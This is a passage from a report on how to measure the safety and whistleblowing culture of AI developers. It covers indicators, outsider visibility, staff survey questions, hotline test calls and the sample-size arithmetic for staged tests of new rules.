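| Voluntary deference | Share of required safety steps that staff complete when they expect no check; logs sampled later, staff survey | Low | High | High | Low |
| Matters no rule covers | Share of reports about a danger that breaks no written rule; case files | Low | High | Fairly high | Hardly any reports |
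| Questions versus allegations | Requests for advice for every accusation; reporting channel | Mostly allegations | Mostly questions | Many of both | Few of either |
| Observed breaches reported | Share of staff who saw a breach and reported it; anonymous survey | Middling | Fairly high | High | Low |
| Anonymous share | Share of reports without a name; reporting channel | High | Low | Fairly low | Unclear |
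| Discipline by seniority | Share of confirmed breaches that lead to a penalty, for senior and junior staff; personnel files | Frequent penalties, possibly a gap | Few penalties | Regular penalties, no gap | Junior staff punished, senior staff spared |
| Overrides of safety decisions | Share of safety reviewers' objections that executives reject; release records | Few where a rule applies, more elsewhere | Few, often without a record | Few, with written reasons | Many, or no record |
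| Retaliation found on follow-up | Setbacks among people who reported, compared with similar colleagues, over 12 months; personnel files | Some, mostly subtle | Little | Little | Common, but nobody checks |

Voluntary deference is the best indicator for telling the two kinds of program apart, because it shows what staff do when they don't expect to be checked. Suppose a developer requires fresh tests for every release but audits only the major ones, and later samples the logs of minor ones. If staff ran the tests for 96 percent of major releases and 60 percent of minor ones, they are mostly responding to audits. If the figures are 96 and 93 percent, most of them would run the tests without audits. If both are near 50 percent, staff often ignore the rule even when audited.

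The sampling changes the behavior it measures, because staff who hear about it will expect a check on minor releases next time. A developer could tell staff in advance that it may look at any log. This would make the measure slightly less reliable, but staff would be less likely to feel trapped. If a company has software read every log, as Anthropic plans to do, every logged step will be watched. The company would then have to look for voluntary deference in conduct that isn't logged, such as conversations with outside evaluators.

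The share of staff reports about matters no rule covers shows whether staff look beyond the checklist. For example, an engineer might object that testers asked each question only once, even though the framework set no number of attempts. But a company could also have a high share because its rules are few and vague, so the figure is useful only if the reader knows how much the rules cover or if the rules stay the same from one year to the next.

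The balance of questions and allegations shows whether staff use the reporting channel mainly to get advice before a breach or to accuse colleagues, usually after one. An employee might ask, for example, whether last month's test still counts. Fewer questions could mean that training has made the rules clearer, so the company should look at what people ask as well as how often.

To measure how many observed breaches staff report, a company has to ask people who did not report. Suppose 1,000 employees answer an anonymous survey, 60 of them saw a breach in the past year, and 24 of the 60 reported it. The share is 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Because the survey counts witnesses rather than breaches, an incident with ten witnesses weighs ten times as much as an incident with one. Even so, a rough estimate is useful because this share is the missing factor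 in the report-volume equation.

The share of reports made anonymously is the weakest of the eight indicators. According to Littler, a law firm for employers, NAVEX's 2025 report put it at about 52 percent in the United States, after an earlier trend toward named reports reversed. Safecall (2026), a British provider, puts it at 56 percent of its cases. A rise could reflect fear of retaliation, as Littler's Gregory Keating expects. It could also reflect technology, because web forms have overtaken the phone and NAVEX finds that people who use them are more likely to withhold their names.

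The design of the reporting channel also affects how many anonymous reports a company receives. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for a system in which an anonymous employee and an investigator can write to each other, and gave OpenAI, Google and Meta none. So Anthropic could receive more anonymous reports than its rivals because its system is better, even if its staff are less afraid.

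How a company handles anonymous reports is a better indicator than how many it receives. The University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced audit committee members judged an allegation of false financial reporting by executives and decided what resources to spend on investigating it. The members could fail to investigate sufficiently when the allegation came through an anonymous channel. A developer could check for the same problem in its own files by comparing how long investigators spend on named and anonymous reports of similar seriousness.

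Comparing how often junior and senior staff are penalized for breaches tests whether a program applies to the people who run it. Suppose managers confirmed 30 breaches of the access rules by junior staff and penalized 24 (80 percent), and confirmed 10 by senior staff and penalized 3 (30 percent). The gap could have an innocent explanation, for instance that the senior breaches were minor, so the comparison should cover only breaches of the same kind. A developer will have few such cases and may need to combine several years of records.

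The number of overrides is informative only alongside the number of objections. If executives overrode none of their safety reviewers' recommendations last year, they may respect the reviewers, or the reviewers may have stopped recommending anything unwelcome. Twelve objections and two overrides, each with written reasons, would be a better sign than no objections and no overrides.

Retaliation is hard to prove in any single case. In NAVEX's data, investigators substantiated 16 percent of retaliation reports, compared with a median of 44 percent for reports of all kinds. Either most accusations of retaliation are mistaken or investigators can seldom establish a manager's motive. NAVEX warns that a low number of retaliation reports does not necessarily mean a low risk of retaliation.

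A company can look for retaliation without establishing the motive in each case by comparing groups of employees. Suppose that within 12 months, 30 of 100 employees who raised concerns had left, lost their main project or received a worse rating, compared with 15 of 100 similar colleagues who had not raised concerns. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 100 comparisons. The gap would not prove retaliation, since people who already get on badly with a manager may report more. But it would justify a closer look at all 30 cases, including those where nobody complained of retaliation. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index scored any points for such monitoring.

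### What outsiders could see

Nearly all of these indicators depend on data that only the company holds, and the company has reasons to make them look good.

| Indicator | Could an outsider see it? | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deference | Only an auditor with access to logs | Hint to teams which logs it will sample |
| Matters no rule covers | Only if the company publishes it | Keep the rules vague, so that more reports fall outside them |
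| Questions versus allegations | Only if published, though an outsider can test how the channel answers a question | Record accusations as requests for advice |
| Observed breaches reported | Partly, through an independent survey | Define "breach" narrowly in the question |
| Anonymous share | Only if published | Press people to give their names |
| Discipline by seniority | Rarely, when a dismissal becomes public | Let senior staff resign before the case closes |
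| Overrides of safety decisions | Partly, where the company must disclose them | Persuade reviewers to withdraw objections before anyone records them |
| Retaliation found on follow-up | Partly, through lawsuits and the press | Delay the reassignment until the 12 months are over |

Companies in other industries publish some of these figures. The Future of Life Institute lists Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as releasing yearly whistleblowing statistics, and AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent did. AIWI asks AI developers to publish the number and outcome of reports, the share made anonymously over time, how satisfied reporters were, and what share of reporters "left" the company afterward. It notes that no major AI company publishes such measures.

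If the indicators are published, a company that expects journalists to compare its share of anonymous reports with a rival's has a reason to discourage anonymity, which would improve the figure but weaken the program. An outside auditor who calculates the indicators from the original files and publishes only a judgment would reduce that incentive. Large developers should already have much of the data, because California requires them to send reports of catastrophic danger to their directors every quarter.

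### Survey questions

A survey is the only practical way to measure what staff believe about a program. Tyler and Blader's questions, some of which NYU Stern published, are a useful start. The questions about conduct use a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very often). All of the questions are about work rules in general, so they need changes to fit safety work. The versions below follow the ideas behind published scales, but nobody has yet checked whether these versions predict anything.

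| What it measures | Question or statement | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deference | How often do you complete a required safety step when nobody would know if you skipped it? | Tyler and Blader |
| Chance of detection | If someone on your team filed an old test result as new, how likely is it that anyone would find out? | Tyler and Blader |
| Consequences | How much would discovery hurt a junior engineer? How much would it hurt a research director? | Tyler and Blader |
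| Legitimacy | The people who decide whether a model is safe to release are entitled to decide. | Tyler and Blader |
| Value congruence | When safety and speed conflict, the company makes the choice I would make. | Tyler and Blader |
| Values orientation | The safety program helps me do right when the rules are unclear. | Weaver and Treviño's concept |
| Compliance orientation | The safety program finds people who break the rules and holds them to account. | Weaver and Treviño's concept |
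| Paper program | The safety program exists to protect top management from blame. | The survey of six companies |
| Observed misconduct | In the past 12 months, have you seen anyone break a safety rule? Did you report it? | Kaptein |

The two statements about orientation avoid words such as "mainly" or "rather than", so an employee can agree with both. A team that agrees strongly with both sees the program as combining values and compliance. A team that rejects both sees it as existing only on paper, whatever the framework contains.

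The statement on legitimacy is about the right to decide, because Tyler and Blader's version gives submissive employees higher scores. A company should add the statement "I would refuse an instruction to skip a required safety test", because a team that scores high on legitimacy and low on refusal would obey a manager who violated the framework.

Same-source bias would remain if each person answered every question, because a person's general mood could affect their answers about both the program and conduct. A company can reduce this bias by asking a random half of each team about the program and the other half about conduct, then comparing teams. A mood shared by a whole team could still link the two sets of answers.

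Small teams are hard to survey anonymously. The group that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge may have eight people, and a manager who sees their answers can guess who gave which. Combining the group's answers with those of other teams protects its members, but the average hides the answers that matter most. The practical solution is for someone outside the company to hold the answers and tell the board only whether a small team differs sharply from the rest.

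### The 70 percent benchmark

The Future of Life Institute's notes on best practice call for at least one anonymized survey in which 70 percent or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and for no credible case of retaliation in the previous 24 months. The institute also wants recent evidence to count twice as much as older evidence, so that companies gain from reforms. The record of reporting culture it compiled for the nine companies in its July 2026 index includes no such survey.

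A survey improves on grading documents because staff can contradict a well-written policy. But the 70 percent benchmark is a judgment about good practice and was not derived from breaches or accidents. A company-wide average can also hide low agreement among the staff whose answers matter most. In a company of 3,000, 2,100 employees could agree while only 24 of the 60 people who evaluate dangerous abilities did. The company would meet the benchmark even though 60 percent of its evaluators were afraid.

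Frightened employees may also be less likely to answer. If half the staff respond and 80 percent of them agree, the company can announce a comfortable pass. But if only half of the rest would have agreed, agreement across the whole staff is 65 percent. A company should therefore publish the response rate with the result.

The statement also covers only fear. The institute's definition of a good reporting culture includes confidence that someone will address the concern, which a person can lack without being afraid. The two OpenAI employees who gave warnings before the Hugging Face breach were not too afraid to speak, but their warnings reportedly went unheeded. A second statement, such as "If I raised a serious safety concern, someone with authority would act on it", would detect a lack of that confidence.

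The retaliation condition is a weaker indicator than the survey, because a count of cases would favor companies whose staff have no safe way to make an accusation. According to the index, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have no public record of whistleblower or retaliation incidents, but all three received an F for governance and accountability. Google scored better and has several disputes on its record. In one, an AI engineer at Google DeepMind claims that the company dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel, and Google denies that it fired him for his opinions. In another, a judge dismissed all the claims of a sales employee who said the company had retaliated against her.

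Deciding which cases are credible is just as hard. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses the OpenAI executive who lost her job after opposing a product launch, and notes that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. Following up on everyone who raised a concern would be more informative than searching for proven cases.

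Results also depend heavily on the wording. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82 percent of AI workers had stayed silent about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent feared that the industry would blacklist them and 40 percent feared losing equity. One company could have both this result and a 70 percent pass, because the agency asked whether workers had ever stayed silent about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy. Someone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated accuracy figure belongs to the 82 percent but may still feel free to report a dangerous model today. The figure is not a sound basis for judging the safety culture of a particular developer.

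### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey

Developers do not publish staff surveys, so the AI Whistleblower Initiative is running one from outside. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take part. The initiative developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. They cover what concerns staff might raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which reporting channels exist.

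AIWI has to check that respondents work at these companies without learning who they are. It relies on how it recruits people, questions about trivial details that only insiders would know, and a later search for contradictory answers. It also monitors how people move through the questionnaire. This is hard to reconcile with its promise to collect no metadata (data about how and when someone answered), and a cautious employee might notice.

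All questions are optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI has promised not to compare or rank companies. This gives staff no reason to make their employer look better or worse, but it also means the survey cannot show which developer has which kind of program. AIWI intends to publish a report but does not appear to have released any results yet.

It has released some findings from an earlier survey of insiders. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview with Koch, the host Nathan Labenz says about half of the respondents doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern. Over 90 percent could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers, and none were confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it.

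The last figure probably reflects who answered more than it reflects the industry, because complete agreement is more likely in a small or like-minded group than in a broad sample. Labenz also donates to AIWI, and he lost his place as an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4 after taking concerns to the board. The finding that half of the respondents doubted their own judgment is more useful, because it concerns something a company can fix. Protection from retaliation does little for an engineer who cannot tell whether she has found a serious problem. She needs someone to ask, so the balance of questions and allegations belongs among the indicators.

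### Test calls

An outsider can measure whether the reporting channel works without anyone's permission. Soltes made four inquiries about possible misconduct to each of nearly 250 companies. One-fifth of the companies had an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email, and about 10 percent did not respond in a timely way.

The inquiries concerned manipulated financial statements, bribery, harassment and discrimination. An earlier draft, *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes 2018), explains that Soltes presented each as a request for guidance about conduct that might occur or continue. The company had to answer such a request, so he could judge the answer, whereas an accusation about the past would have led to an internal investigation that he could not observe.

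Soltes found twelve kinds of obstacle, many of which made a channel unusable rather than just slow. Yet more than 90 percent of companies replied in good time, and they were as ready to respond to reports of harassment and discrimination as to reports about financial matters. He concluded that critics exaggerate when they say companies routinely ignore reports. A dead phone line may therefore be due to neglect rather than a wish to discourage reports.

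The content of the answers was more revealing than their speed. Most companies asked for more information before giving advice. In the bribery case, companies that a statistical model predicted to have weak internal controls asked nothing further and said it was acceptable to proceed. Thirteen percent of the companies explicitly discouraged anonymity, which made reporting less safe. Companies with predicted control weaknesses or more recent regulatory violations, where staff had the most to report, were more likely to do this.

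Test calls check only the first reply, so an ethics line can pass even if nobody investigates the reports it receives. The line at ADT, a security company, would have passed, but Soltes quotes a manager there who wrote that it received over 100 fraud allegations a year and that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years were about a single scheme that cost the company over $100,000. If someone had followed up the first call, the loss might have been only $7,000.

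Soltes proposes that the FBI make test calls to company hotlines before prosecutors decide on charges, so that a company cannot repair its hotline after it gets into trouble. The same method would suit AI developers. OpenAI and Meta have public web addresses for their reporting lines, and the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks for its promise to confirm receipt of a report within seven days, which an outsider could check. Where only employees can reach the reporting channel, an auditor or the board could run the test.

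A good test question is one the rules do not settle. For example, the caller might ask whether it was enough for a team to ask each question in a biology test only once. Staff on a channel built to catch offenders would probably reply that no rule had been broken, while staff on one built to help would pass the question to someone who understands testing. False reports waste investigators' time and can harm innocent people, so testers should name no one and identify themselves as testers once they have the answer.

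### A staged test

Indicators describe a program, but they do not show whether a change to it caused an improvement. To find out, a developer could introduce the change to teams in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. For example, a company with 80 teams of 20 people might require a reviewer outside the team to answer every safety objection in writing. It could introduce the rule to 20 randomly chosen teams every three months and survey everyone before the start and at the end of each quarter.

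After six months, 40 teams have the new rule and 40 do not. If a public dispute frightens the whole company in the meantime, it affects both groups, so the difference between them still reflects the rule. Each team can also be compared with its own earlier answers. Every team has the rule by the end of the year, which makes the test easier to justify to staff than one that leaves half of them out.

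Whether the test can detect anything depends on the number of people. To compare two shares, p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5 percent significance, so the test will find a difference one time in twenty when none exists. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, so the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five.

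If the share of staff who commit misconduct in a year falls from 2 to 1 percent, the bracket is 0.0196 + 0.0099 and the difference is 0.01, so each group needs about 2,300 people. If agreement with a survey statement rises from 50 to 60 percent, each group needs about 385. Small shares require large groups because there are so few events to count. If the share who commit a serious breach falls from 0.2 to 0.1 percent, each group needs about 23,500 people, more than any AI developer could supply.

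These figures assume that every person is independent, but members of a team share a manager, deadlines and habits. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence as the share of all variation that lies between teams. For teams of m people, the required number is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 people per team and a correlation of 0.05, that is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which nearly doubles both numbers.

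| Change to detect | People per group, if independent | People per group, in teams of 20 | Teams per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconduct falls from 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 4,500 | 226 |
| Agreement rises from 50% to 60% | 385 | 750 | 38 |

The company with 80 teams could therefore test the survey answer, with 40 teams in each group at the halfway point. It could not test the fall in misconduct, which would take about 450 teams. The survey test also has little margin. If only 14 people in each team respond, its power drops to about 75 percent. If the intraclass correlation is 0.10, which is plausible because Kaptein found that much depended on immediate managers, each group needs 56 teams. Using all the quarterly surveys, instead of only the halfway one, would recover some of the lost power.

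Survey answers measure conduct only indirectly, and people may give better answers because they know the company is trying something new. The developer could also run an exercise in which it tells staff that some files will contain planted errors, puts a copied test result into one file per team, and counts the teams that report it. With 40 teams in each group, the exercise could detect a rise from 50 to 80 percent of teams reporting the error, but not a smaller rise.

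Some changes do not suit a staged test. A company that knows how to keep model weights safer should not leave half its teams unprotected just to have a comparison, and a ban on retaliation that covered only some teams would be absurd. A staged test can also understate a new rule's effect, because staff in waiting teams will hear about the rule from colleagues and may start to write objections before it reaches them.

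Several developers together might reach 450 teams. They would have to agree on a definition of misconduct and let an outside body hold the data, since none would want a rival to see its breaches.
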